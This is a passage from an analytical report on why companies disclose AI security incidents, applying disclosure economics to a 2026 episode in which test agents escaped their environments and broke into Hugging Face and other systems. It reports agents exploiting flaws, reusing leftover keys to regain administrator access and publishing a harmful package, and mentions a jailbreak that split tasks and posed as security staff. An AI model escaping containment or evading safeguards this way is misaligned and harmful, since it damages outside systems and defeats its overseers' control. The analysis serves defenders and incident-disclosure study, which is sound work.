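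*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises the general result that a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the threshold news must reach before a company discloses it. It also reports Verrecchia's later finding that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms a company more. By that logic, a company that has clearly finished its investigation has less scope to stay silent than one still examining its logs.

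The proprietary cost of disclosure can change over time. Zhu points out in lecture slides on the 1983 model that when this cost falls, so does the threshold for disclosure, which would explain why some news comes out late. For example, the name of a flawed product is most useful to attackers before the maker has dealt with the flaw. OpenAI withheld Artifactory's name for a week.

Verrecchia's original model treats the cost of disclosure as fixed, regardless of the news. In *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (2020), Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor instead let the cost grow with how much the manager knows that outsiders do not. Their version seems to fit an AI developer better. Customers could learn a great deal about the risk of another incident from how OpenAI trained the unnamed research model and what else the model can do, but competitors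 would want the same information.

### When nobody knows whether there is anything to tell

The harm disclosure does to a company cannot explain all silence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that rivals cannot use, such as an earnings forecast, which would move the share price without changing the earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether the manager has any such information. Milgrom had avoided this problem by assuming that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He left the case where the buyer cannot verify it for later work.

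If labels are free again but half of the sellers have never counted their apples, buyers cannot tell those sellers from the ones who counted and disliked the result. In the standard version of Dye's model, an unlabelled box is then worth about 41 apples, and every seller who has counted fewer than that says nothing. If 90% of sellers have counted, the figure drops to 24. At 99% it is still nine, so sellers with the fewest apples benefit from silence even when very few sellers have not counted.

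AI developers in the summer of 2026 were in much the same position as those sellers. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines were online until the July review, so its silence in May and June was honest. But a customer could not tell that silence from the silence of a company that had no incidents or one that was hiding them.

Unlike Dye's managers, a developer can decide whether to look for incidents. A company that has never searched its old test runs can truthfully say that it knows of no incident. After a search, it may no longer be able to say so, and the search may also start a reporting deadline or create documents that a litigant can demand. Searching does let the company stop the faulty tests and warn the victims, and makes it less likely to learn of an incident from an outsider. But a company that thinks only about the next sale has a reason not to search.

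Customers can weaken that reason by asking companies how they searched for incidents, as well as whether they found any. Anthropic disclosed how many runs it had reviewed and what it had looked for, and it encouraged other laboratories to do the same. Once one developer has published such figures, a competitor that says it knows of no incidents can expect to be asked whether it has checked. In the apple example, this corresponds to buyers starting to believe that 90% of sellers have counted their apples.

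*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, studies investors who sometimes know whether a company has received information. A company will disclose worse news when investors are more likely to know whether it has any. Outside researchers can have this effect on AI developers. After the Nightingale Collective found the wiki posts, reporters already knew that something had happened and only had to ask OpenAI what it was.

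How investors price a company's shares depends on which of the two explanations for silence applies. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, found that the shares trade below their expected value when investors know that the manager is informed and that disclosure is costly. When investors doubt whether the manager knows anything, the shares can trade above that value, so a company can benefit from a manager who is uninformed or appears to be. Their model also implies that public information can increase voluntary disclosure rather than replace it.

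### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A software supplier has had an AI security incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Buyers would value the supplier at 80 if they knew about the incident. Candour adds 3, because some buyers prefer a supplier that tells them about problems, and the proprietary cost subtracts 6. If the supplier discloses, its value is therefore 80 + 3 − 6 = 77.

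If the supplier says nothing and the incident stays hidden, buyers value it at 95. That is slightly below the value of a supplier with a clean record, since they allow for the chance that it is hiding something. If someone else exposes the incident, the value drops to 65, because buyers now hold both the incident and the concealment against it. With a chance of exposure *p*, silence is worth on average

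95(1 − *p*) + 65*p* = 95 − 30*p*.

Disclosure is better when 77 is greater than 95 − 30*p*, that is, when *p* is above 60%. A supplier that thinks it has an even chance of keeping the secret will keep quiet.

Now suppose several competitors disclose their own incidents. Buyers become more suspicious of suppliers that have reported nothing and value them at 85. Silence is then worth 85 − 20*p*, and the threshold falls to 40%. The same supplier, still with an even chance of exposure, should now disclose, although nothing about its own incident has changed.

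| Situation | Disclosure yields | Silence yields if the incident stays hidden | Silence yields if someone exposes it | Disclosure pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few competitors have disclosed | 77 | 95 | 65 | 60% |
| Several competitors have disclosed | 77 | 85 | 65 | 40% |
| Few have disclosed, no proprietary cost | 83 | 95 | 65 | 40% |
| Several have disclosed, no proprietary cost | 83 | 85 | 65 | 10% |

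In the third row, removing the proprietary cost has the same effect as a round of disclosures by competitors. With both changes, a 10% chance of exposure is enough to make disclosure worthwhile. If buyers' suspicion pushed a silent supplier's value below 77, disclosure would be the better choice even with no chance of exposure, as in Grossman's argument.

The prices of 95 and 85 reflect the doubt Dye describes about whether a silent supplier is hiding an incident. If a supplier with a clean record is worth 100 and one with an incident is worth 80, a price of 95 means buyers think one in four silent suppliers is hiding an incident. A price of 85 means they think three in four are.

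The example leaves out two things that make silence more attractive in practice. First, exposure may come only after the supplier has signed the contract it cares about, so a manager with a short horizon will give the 65 less weight. Second, a company can admit that an incident happened, which protects it against the charge of concealment, but withhold the technical detail, which is usually where most of the proprietary cost lies. Meta's press statement did this.

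### The benefit that others collect

A company that weighs only its own gains and losses leaves out what its disclosure is worth to other companies. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search in which Anthropic found its three incidents, and two of the affected companies could then begin repairs. OpenAI received nothing for that. When a company bears all the downsides of disclosure and others get much of the benefit, it will tend to publish less than would be best overall.

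In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Some of what one firm learns can also protect the other. Gordon and his colleagues deliberately left competition out of the model. A breach costs a firm a fixed amount whether or not the other firm suffers one, and neither firm's profits rise when the other is breached.

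If an outside body can enforce sharing, both firms gain. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on security on their own, and half of each firm's spending also protects the other when they share. In the simplest version of the model, each firm then spends about 6.7 and receives the equivalent of 3.3 from its partner, so both are as safe as before at two-thirds of the price. In other versions, security improves, or gets slightly worse because the firms cut spending too far, but the total expected cost always falls.

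Without enforcement, each firm chooses for itself how much to share, and the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. A firm that shares more allows its partner to spend less on security, which leaves the partner with less to pass back, so sharing raises the sharer's own costs. Each would like to free-ride on the other's work. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said that their company notified nobody after a security incident. They propose charging each member for the other's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. To set the amounts, the organiser would need to know every member's potential losses and chances of a breach, which nobody knows for AI developers.

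The pessimistic prediction depends on Gordon and colleagues' assumption that what a firm learns from others replaces some of its own effort, or at least never makes that effort more valuable. They call the opposite case unrealistic in a footnote, but the events of July call this into question. Anthropic reacted to OpenAI's news by doing more security work, because a warning that such escapes happen made a search of its own records more worthwhile. If warnings generally have this effect, the paper's algebra gives the opposite result. The partner does more work after receiving the information, and the firm that shared it gains, provided the partner shares its findings in return. A method for fixing a known fault probably does replace effort, while news of an unsuspected kind of fault is more likely to increase it.

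*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms that sell similar products. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing carries a "leakage cost" because details of a firm's breaches may get out and drive customers away. It also makes customers more confident in the other firm's product, because that firm benefits from what the first one learned.

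A firm can gain from helping its rival in this way, because a rival that faces stronger demand raises its prices, which lets the first firm charge more too. Price pressure is greatest between close competitors, so Gal-Or and Ghose predict that firms share more when customers can switch between their products more easily. In their model, larger firms also share more, and sharing by one firm encourages the other to share. If one firm commits first, both share more than if they decide at the same time. They never share everything, because the leakage cost eventually becomes too high.

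The model's prediction may not hold for AI developers, even though they are large and compete closely, because two of its conditions are doubtful in their case. One is that a firm's sharing must increase demand for its competitor's product. If sharing reduces that demand, the model predicts that neither firm will share anything. A frank account of an escaped agent might reassure customers that the industry is learning, but it might also put them off agents altogether.

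The other condition, which Gal-Or and Ghose mostly assume, is that a firm's security spending does not depend on how much it sells. When it does, shared information lowers the rival's cost per sale, the rival cuts its prices, and the incentive to free-ride returns. An AI developer that monitors its customers' agents pays to monitor every session, so a good part of its security spending probably grows with sales.

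Both papers deal with information exchanged between members of a sharing arrangement. A public account also reaches attackers, litigants and companies that have nothing to offer in return, so the temptation to let others publish instead is probably even stronger.

### The order in which the laboratories came forward

Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, surveyed two decades of research on disclosure and found no unifying theory, only stylised models that each explain a small part of it. Some of these models fit the events of July to September 2026 better than others.

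The chance of exposure is the explanation that fits best. For OpenAI, Meta and Google, that chance was far above the thresholds in the example, because Hugging Face or reporters already had the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed first because its users needed to replace their access tokens and would not have known to do so unless it told them.

Anthropic's disclosure is the hardest to explain this way, because the company faced little risk of exposure until it contacted its victims. That risk can help explain why it published soon afterwards, but not why it searched its records or told the victims. Another possible motive, from Grossman's model, is that a seller does not want buyers to mistake it for a worse one. At the end of its post, Anthropic stressed that its models had gone online through an open connection while OpenAI's had exploited a new vulnerability, and that its newest model was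 the one that stopped on its own. A company can draw such a contrast only after a competitor has disclosed something worse.

OpenAI was the first of the developers to disclose, although its attack on Hugging Face was the most serious incident known at the time. Under the simplest form of unravelling, the companies with the mildest incidents would have spoken first. This order does not refute Grossman's and Milgrom's models, in which unravelling happens in buyers' reasoning rather than over weeks. A fairer test is whether the early disclosures made silence untenable for the other companies. The Next Web reported in August, as Constantin recalled in September, that one testing firm was behind the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anyone who knew which other developers used that firm could have started asking questions, yet Google stayed silent for weeks. Perhaps too few customers had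 reason to suspect Google, which would be Dye's explanation, or perhaps their suspicion did the company too little harm to matter.

In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a firm that commits to openness induces the next one to be more open too. Anthropic did follow OpenAI with a long account, but Meta then issued a short statement and Google disclosed even less, contrary to the model's prediction.

None of this proves that one disclosure caused the next, except in Anthropic's case. Meta and Google probably learned of their incidents from Irregular, though they may also have felt pressure from their competitors' openness. The four announcements concerned the same faulty test environment, so they were not independent decisions. The order may also reflect that some companies took longer to investigate or had more cautious lawyers.

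The sequence also includes only companies whose incidents became public. It omits developers that searched their logs and found nothing, and those that found a break-in but kept quiet because they judged, perhaps correctly, that nobody else would find it.

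## Which technical details help other defenders?

Other companies began using the 2026 accounts within days, and one of the most valuable uses needed hardly any technical detail. Anthropic searched its test records because OpenAI had disclosed in its notice of 21 July that models had got online from an environment that should have been sealed.

OpenAI also gave a more specific detail, the kind of hacking test its agents were taking, which led Anthropic to audit its own runs of two similar benchmarks with particular care. But the three incidents Anthropic disclosed came from other exercises, in Irregular's environment. A developer that looked only for a repeat of OpenAI's circumstances would have missed them.

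Anthropic's first review also missed an incident because it overlooked a separate batch of transcripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The company later scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January 2026. OpenAI's short notice therefore led indirectly to the discovery of a break-in more than six months old.

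### What security teams did with the accounts

Elastic, which sells software for detecting attacks, listed detection rules for each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion. The rules already existed, so the published accounts of the intrusion mainly helped Elastic's customers decide which ones to switch on. Elastic also replayed the intrusion with mock data to demonstrate a tool that groups related alerts. It has an interest in finding that its products cover the attack, though it said it was not claiming complete coverage.

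Hugging Face's long timeline of 27 July helped other defenders less than its length suggests. Deepwatch, another security vendor, had already used the short notices to advise customers to look for rapid bursts of automated commands, connections that kept moving between public services, and access to credentials straight after data processing. The timeline let Elastic describe more exactly how the agents had got in and which logs would show the use of stolen credentials. At one point Elastic still had to give examples, because neither company had published a full list of the programs that handled untrusted data.

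The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, wrote its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for managers. Hundreds of chief information security officers reviewed it before it came out, on the same day as the timeline. It covers detection, insurance and legal liability, and includes a checklist of actions for the current week, month and quarter.

In TryHackMe's exercise *The Agent That Went Rogue*, students investigate an intrusion modelled on this one. Its makers had no access to the real logs, which nobody had published, so they invented 279 events to represent about 17,600. Students can practise the method on these events, but they cannot learn how messy a real agent's records are or test a detection rule against real logs.

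JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, benefited mostly from what OpenAI told it in private. According to its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog fixed the reported flaws, updated its cloud service and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade. Willison noticed that the release notes credited OpenAI staff with reporting eight flaws.

Hugging Face's complaint that commercial models had blocked its forensic work may also have had an effect. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company to its trusted access programme, which The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes as access to OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters. This gave Hugging Face an alternative but didn't remove the original obstacle, because the longer account named the models that had refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable (Forlini,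 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

The complaint was useful to other defenders even without the models' names. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised security teams to test their AI tools on real malicious material before an emergency, and to keep a model they can run themselves. Hugging Face had pointed out that running their own model also keeps the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

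### The parts of a technical account

The table shows who can use each part of an account. "Buyers" are customers choosing a supplier, and "litigants" include public authorities that sue.

| Detail | Use to defenders | Who else can use it | Would a general statement serve defenders as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Search their own logs for the same dates; decide how fast they must be able to respond | Litigants, to show when the company knew; buyers and rivals, to judge its speed | For planning, yes; for searching logs, no |
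| Root cause | Find and fix the same weakness | Attackers, until users install the fix; litigants; buyers; rivals of the company or its supplier | No, if others run the same product, but its name and the safe version are usually enough |
| Indicators of compromise | Check whether the same attacker reached them | Attackers, who learn which traces to change; litigants, to identify more victims | No, though the company can send them privately |
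| Model behaviour | Recognise an agent in their logs; improve tests and monitoring | Rivals, to learn about abilities and training; attackers, to learn what agents can do; buyers; litigants | Often for network defenders; seldom for other AI developers |
| Missed warnings | Check that their own alerts reach someone who will act | Litigants, to argue negligence; rivals' sales staff; buyers | Largely, if it explains why the warning failed |
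| Damage | Decide whether to replace credentials or warn customers | Litigants; buyers; rivals; attackers looking for valuable targets | For bystanders, yes; for anyone affected, no |
| Repairs | Copy what worked and avoid what failed | Attackers, to see which defences remain; buyers; rivals; litigants, to argue that a fix was available earlier | Partly, since a vague promise of "stronger controls" gives nobody anything to copy |

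#### Timeline

OpenAI reported that its agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a human attacker whose AI agents worked through a company's network in about ten hours. A security team that reviews weekend alerts on Monday morning would be too slow to stop either. The team can learn this from an approximate duration, such as "within half a day", without a minute-by-minute timeline.

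Exact dates help anyone whose services the agents may have passed through. Logs are often too large to search without a date range, and companies delete old ones. Hugging Face gave the dates as 9 to 13 July, so other defenders knew which logs to check first.

#### Root cause

Hugging Face and OpenAI first gave different accounts of how the agents got into Hugging Face. The Record noted on 21 July that Hugging Face blamed a malicious dataset, while OpenAI blamed stolen credentials and an unknown flaw. OpenAI's later report showed that these were parts of the same attack, because the agents had used exposed credentials to upload harmful datasets. A defender who relied on only one company's notice might have fixed only part of the problem.

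The name of the flawed product was more useful to most readers than an explanation of the flaw. Hugging Face's timeline mentioned only the type of software, and thousands of companies use some product of that type. OpenAI named Artifactory on 28 July, when a fix was available. Three days later, the Dutch government's Nationaal Cyber Security Centrum issued an advisory, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), that cited OpenAI's notice.

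In its notice, OpenAI also disclosed that somebody had already attacked Artifactory, which is information that vulnerability databases can lack. It helps administrators because they often install fixes first for products that have been attacked. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* (2026), the official record of one of the eight flaws, scores its severity at 8.8 out of 10 but lists no known exploitation as of 27 July. That may be correct for this flaw, since OpenAI also reported some that its models found during the later review.

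#### Indicators of compromise

Elastic argued that fixed indicators would soon be outdated in a case like this because the agents kept moving their control channel between ordinary public services. It advised defenders to watch for outcomes instead, such as a data-processing program that starts collecting passwords. An attacker can change an address in seconds but still needs credentials to go further.

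Indicators stay useful longer when they come from the software under attack. When other attackers began exploiting Artifactory in September, The Stack shared a researcher's list of log entries that would reveal a compromise. These entries depend on how Artifactory works, so an attacker can't avoid them just by moving to another server.

A company can also share indicators only with those who can act on them. Anthropic's model had published a harmful package on PyPI, a public software library, and Anthropic sent the package's indicators to the PyPI team. PyPI's security systems had already removed the package after about an hour, so publishing the indicators would mainly have helped the owners of the 15 systems that ran it.

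#### Model behaviour

Hugging Face's investigators noticed that the agents, unlike a careful human intruder, repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed commands, and left encryption keys behind. Elastic recommended using these signs as context for an investigation and warned against blocking activity based on them alone.

Some details of an agent's behaviour are more useful for judging intent than for detection. An engineer at Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a mode that only simulates the result. That is reassuring about this agent but of little use to network defenders.

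Other AI developers need far more detail, because they must check whether their own training produces the same behaviour. The review by METR and Redwood Research ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune (2026). Another laboratory can't learn what to change from OpenAI's statement in July that the agents were "hyperfocused" on their test.

#### Missed warnings

The early warnings described in OpenAI's report brought the company bad publicity. Axios put them in its headline, ahead of the company's account of its repairs. Litigants trying to show that an attack was foreseeable, as California is in its lawsuit, will also look at this part of the report first.

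Disclosure still benefits other defenders considerably. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. Hugging Face's system connected the signs of an attack but, according to TryHackMe, did not raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team. Both companies had working detection but lost time afterwards. Another company could learn this from two sentences that leave out team names and alert times.

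Outsiders have checked the alerts of 27 June and 5 July least. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Anthropic later agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with the reviewers.

#### Damage and repairs

Hugging Face, as quoted by Schneier, said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to the test. So most users could stop worrying once they had replaced their access tokens. A vaguer phrase such as "a limited set of data" would have left customers wondering whether their own data was included.

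Describing the damage precisely also helps people who were not affected. After news reports that the agents had accessed Modal's systems, Hugging Face changed its timeline to make clear that the agents had got into only one customer's application there. Modal's other customers could not have known from the first version that they had no reason to act.

Defenders can learn more from the repairs that failed than from those that worked, because the failures show why deleting an intruder's accounts is not enough. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July, and agents got out again within days. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's report, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. JFrog concluded that companies must assume agents will find and use any resource within reach.

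### Does publication speed up attacks?

Economists and information-systems researchers have studied this question for software flaws since the early 2000s. They measured what happened after someone published a flaw, but an account of an incident includes more than the flaw.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used alerts from intrusion-detection systems to compare flaws whose finders published everything at once with flaws that went through limited disclosure. A 2011 version of the work used data from 960 clients of an American security provider. Full disclosure brought the first attack forward, made attacks spread faster and exposed a larger share of the potential targets. It did not increase the total number of attacks, so its main effect was to make them happen earlier, when fewer users had installed a fix.

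The effect was stronger when many flaws became public around the same time. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may take advantage of these periods because defenders are busy. If so, a batch of flaws like the eight in Artifactory carries more risk than eight flaws disclosed over a year.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang recorded attacks on honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract intruders. When a vendor released a fix for a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. The fix reveals the flaw because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program.

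Publication helps by putting pressure on vendors to fix flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora and colleagues used records from CERT, which coordinates the handling of flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus. They found that publishing a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

These findings support publishing the cause of an incident after the fix is out and users have had time to install it. They give little reason to withhold a timeline, an explanation of missed warnings or a list of the damage, because an attacker can't learn from these how to exploit a flaw.

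#### Attackers who use AI

The older studies describe people who had to understand an advisory and write a working attack. AI agents can now do much of that. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents found that their machine had a recently published flaw, retrieved a public exploit and adapted it until it worked. An agent can use a technical account of an incident in the same way if the account contains a working method and readers have not fixed the weakness.

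Attacks can begin within hours or days of a flaw's disclosure. daily.dev reported that attackers exploited a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, less than ten hours after its disclosure. JFrog disclosed another critical Artifactory flaw on 28 August 2026, and attacks on it began within three or four days. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), by 2 September the flaw was on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack.

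OpenAI's technical report came out two days before JFrog's announcement and may have drawn attackers' attention to Artifactory. But according to Forkast, JFrog's technology chief said the new flaw was unrelated to the ones OpenAI's agents used. The Stack noted that attackers could learn how the new flaw worked from the fix and from a public demonstration. Techzine's *Software targeted in Hugging Face attack exploited again* says that either people or automated agents could have carried out the attacks. A critical flaw with a published demonstration would probably have attracted attacks anyway.

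The direction of Mitra and Ransbotham's result very likely still holds, but the size of the effect may have changed in two opposing ways. Publishing an attack method before users have installed the fix is more dangerous now because more attackers can use it at once. But withholding the method after the fix is out protects users for less time than it used to, because an AI model can help an attacker work it out from the fix. Both changes make fast repair more important. JFrog reached the same conclusion, though it had an interest in doing so because it had just released a fix quickly.

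### An account too thin to act on

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign.

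Security researchers soon complained that they could not act on the report because it contained no indicators of compromise. An organisation that feared it was one of the 30 had nothing to search for. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that existing products already detected the standard techniques it described. Without evidence to check, some critics dismissed the whole account as marketing. The SANS Internet Storm Center suspected the same of OpenAI's first notice in July 2026.

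Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, one of the few figures that a defender might have used. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. An alarm set to the first figure would not have gone off.

The news site BleepingComputer reported at the time that Anthropic had not answered its request for technical information. Anthropic's report contains a partial defence: the company had banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. If it reached every victim, those who most urgently needed a warning already had one. Anthropic also saw the campaign through its own service, and much of the evidence inside the victims' networks was not its to publish. Elastic's later point about short-lived indicators suggests that a list of addresses might soon have been out of date.

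The espionage report was more useful to other AI developers than to network defenders. It described how the attackers got round Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of a security company and splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks, and other laboratories could test these methods on their own models. Network defenders learned that attackers were using AI to work faster, but the report listed no indicators and did not identify which weakness to fix first. Hugging Face's first notice in July 2026 also listed no indicators, but it identified which part of the system had failed and explained what to do.

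## Does disclosure protect or damage a company's reputation?

A good technical account of an incident helps other defenders, whether it helps or hurts the company that wrote it. Researchers have mostly measured the effect on the company through its share price, because investors react within days and price changes are easy to compare across many incidents.

### Share prices after disclosed and withheld attacks

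Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared attacks that companies revealed themselves with attacks that outsiders exposed. Their sample covers 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days and said nothing. In a third group, outsiders found the attack and the company called it immaterial or ignored the reports.

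The table shows how each group's shares moved relative to the whole market, starting one trading day before the news.

| Group | Attacks | Three days after the news | A month after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then found by outsiders | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Found by outsiders, treated as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls in the withheld group are statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study detected no average loss for companies that announced their own attacks.

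Silence didn't necessarily cost the other companies almost three percentage points, because companies choose which incidents to reveal, and Amir and his colleagues argue that they mostly reveal the milder ones. On a ten-point severity index, based on factors such as the type of data and the number of records stolen, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32. In 32 cases the company itself later estimated the damage, which averaged 1.81% of its market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones. Both differences are consistent with the argument, but either could be due to chance.

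The damage estimates allow a rough guess at how much hiding an attack lowers a company's share price. Shares fell by about as much as the company said the attack had cost when it disclosed the attack, but by about twice the stated cost when it withheld the attack, which leaves 1.75 percentage points unexplained. Some of that may be a penalty for hiding the attack, because investors wonder what else the managers are hiding. But the estimates come from few companies, a handful of very expensive attacks dominate the averages, and companies may understate their own losses.

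Companies that stayed silent longer had larger falls in share price. When a company had known about an attack for at least 14 days before it became public, the average loss over the month was 4.83%. The concealment could explain this, but companies may also have stayed silent longest about the worst attacks.

The companies that disclosed also had more financial analysts following them than those that didn't (about 14 on average, compared with ten), and they had reported far fewer weaknesses in their financial controls. Investors may have reacted less harshly to them because they were better run.

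From the same figures, Amir and colleagues estimated how likely investors must think a hidden attack is before a manager discloses one. They used Dye's model, in which investors mark down a silent company by the probability that it is hiding an attack multiplied by the expected loss. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager will disclose, their average of 0.72% implies that the largest is 1.44%. Withheld attacks cost 3.56% on average. Since 1.44 is 40% of 3.56, managers disclose a loss of that size only once investors think there is about a 40% chance of a hidden attack. If part of the 3.56% is a penalty for concealment, the true probability is higher.

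*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that companies withhold news of attacks more from fear of lawsuits than because the attacks were immaterial, which is the reason they usually give. According to the article, litigation follows disclosure almost automatically. A company that keeps an attack secret avoids both the lawsuit and the bad publicity.

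#### Other market studies

Studies of attack announcements in general disagree about how much the announcements hurt companies. Arcuri, Brogi and Gandolfi, in *How does cyber crime affect firms?*, found substantial negative stock returns after announcements between 1995 and 2015. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found a short-lived fall in returns for companies hacked for the first time, but also changes in company policy that lasted up to five years.

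In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Shinichi Kamiya and four co-authors tried to separate reputational damage from the direct cost of cyberattacks. They found that when an attack exposed customers' financial information, shareholders lost much more than the direct cost, and they attributed the difference largely to lost reputation. Larger companies' sales also grew more slowly after these attacks. Attacks that exposed no such information had no significant effect on share prices. On this evidence, the damage to a company's reputation depends heavily on what the intruder took, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which exposed five datasets and some credentials, is among the milder cases.

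Companies that voluntarily disclosed information about their security had a higher market value in a 2010 study by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and Tashfeen Sohail, as Amir and his colleagues note. This is limited evidence about the effect of publishing a post-mortem, because the study looked at annual reports, where most such statements describe precautions and risks rather than incidents. Successful companies may also simply write more about security.

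Under Amir's definition, Hugging Face, Anthropic and, on 21 July, OpenAI would count as disclosers. Google would count as a withholder because it had known about its incidents for about seven weeks when Bloomberg reported them. OpenAI would also count as a withholder in the case of the German wiki if, as Fortune reported, employees had known for weeks. The same company can be in both groups in one summer, which makes it hard to say what reputation for candour it has earned.

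### Breaking one's own bad news

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher keeps the bad news the same and decides who reveals it. Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for disclosing a damaging fact before an opponent can.

The idea that revealing bad news yourself does less damage comes from the courtroom. In a 1993 paper by Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle, mock jurors were more lenient towards a defendant when his own lawyer revealed his criminal record than when the prosecutor did. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to organisations in 2005. Their participants found an organisation more credible when it announced its own crisis than when someone else announced it, and those who found it credible also thought the crisis less severe.

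The effect has limits. An earlier study by Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper found that journalists trusted a spokesperson more for disclosing a crisis voluntarily, but they also became more interested in the story and did not plan to write about it more kindly. In a 2003 mock-trial experiment by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams, the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the early confession was a tactic. These experiments also measure first impressions of invented cases, usually among students, and do not test what happens when facts that the organisation left out emerge later.

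### FireEye in December 2020

Advocates of openness often cite FireEye, an American security company. On 8 December 2020 it announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. It published more than 300 countermeasures so that others could detect the stolen tools. Five days later it revealed that the attacker had got in through a tampered update to SolarWinds' network software. Thousands of organisations, including several US government departments, had installed the same update.

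FireEye's shares fell roughly 13%, from a close of about $15.50 before the announcement to about $13.50 the next day. By the end of the month they were at about $23.

The first fall in FireEye's shares probably reflects how investors took the news, because little else had happened to the company that day. The recovery is much harder to attribute to its candour. The SolarWinds discovery frightened companies and governments into spending more on security, and shares in other security companies rose too. FireEye also sells investigations, so finding the largest espionage campaign in years demonstrated its product. If it had found only the theft of its own tools, it would have promptly disclosed a failure to protect itself, with no such demonstration to offset it.

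Hugging Face's position in July 2026 was the closest to FireEye's. It was a victim, published within days, and gave advice that was useful to others. OpenAI's position was different because its own agents were the intruders.

### Credit and criticism in 2026

OpenAI received credit for publishing. Anthropic commended it in July, and a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), thanked OpenAI for sharing details that Anthropic had used to build simulated tests for its own models. METR called the access it had received an excellent precedent for independent investigation.

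Neither Anthropic nor METR was a disinterested judge. Anthropic had its own incidents to explain and went on to say why OpenAI's were different. METR took no payment, but it depends on AI companies for access and wants others to follow OpenAI's example. Hugging Face's chief executive had also praised OpenAI, but in a statement that OpenAI published. Their praise shouldn't be dismissed, because they had seen more evidence than most of OpenAI's critics, but it is little evidence of what customers thought.

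Critics were using OpenAI's disclosure against it within four days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 25 July that experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. They could argue this only because OpenAI had said what its models did.

Blame also fell on people more than on models. After OpenAI described the incident in August as a "warning shot", Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Infosecurity Magazine that humans had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to continue after the warning signs. OpenAI had published the evidence for the last point in its own report.

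#### Facts in instalments

Most of the lasting criticism was about how OpenAI disclosed the facts. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed what was still missing when the technical report appeared. OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. It gave a hypothetical example of an agent's message, though its staff had shown real ones at a conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's shorter document, which included code and evidence from its systems, had become the standard of comparison.

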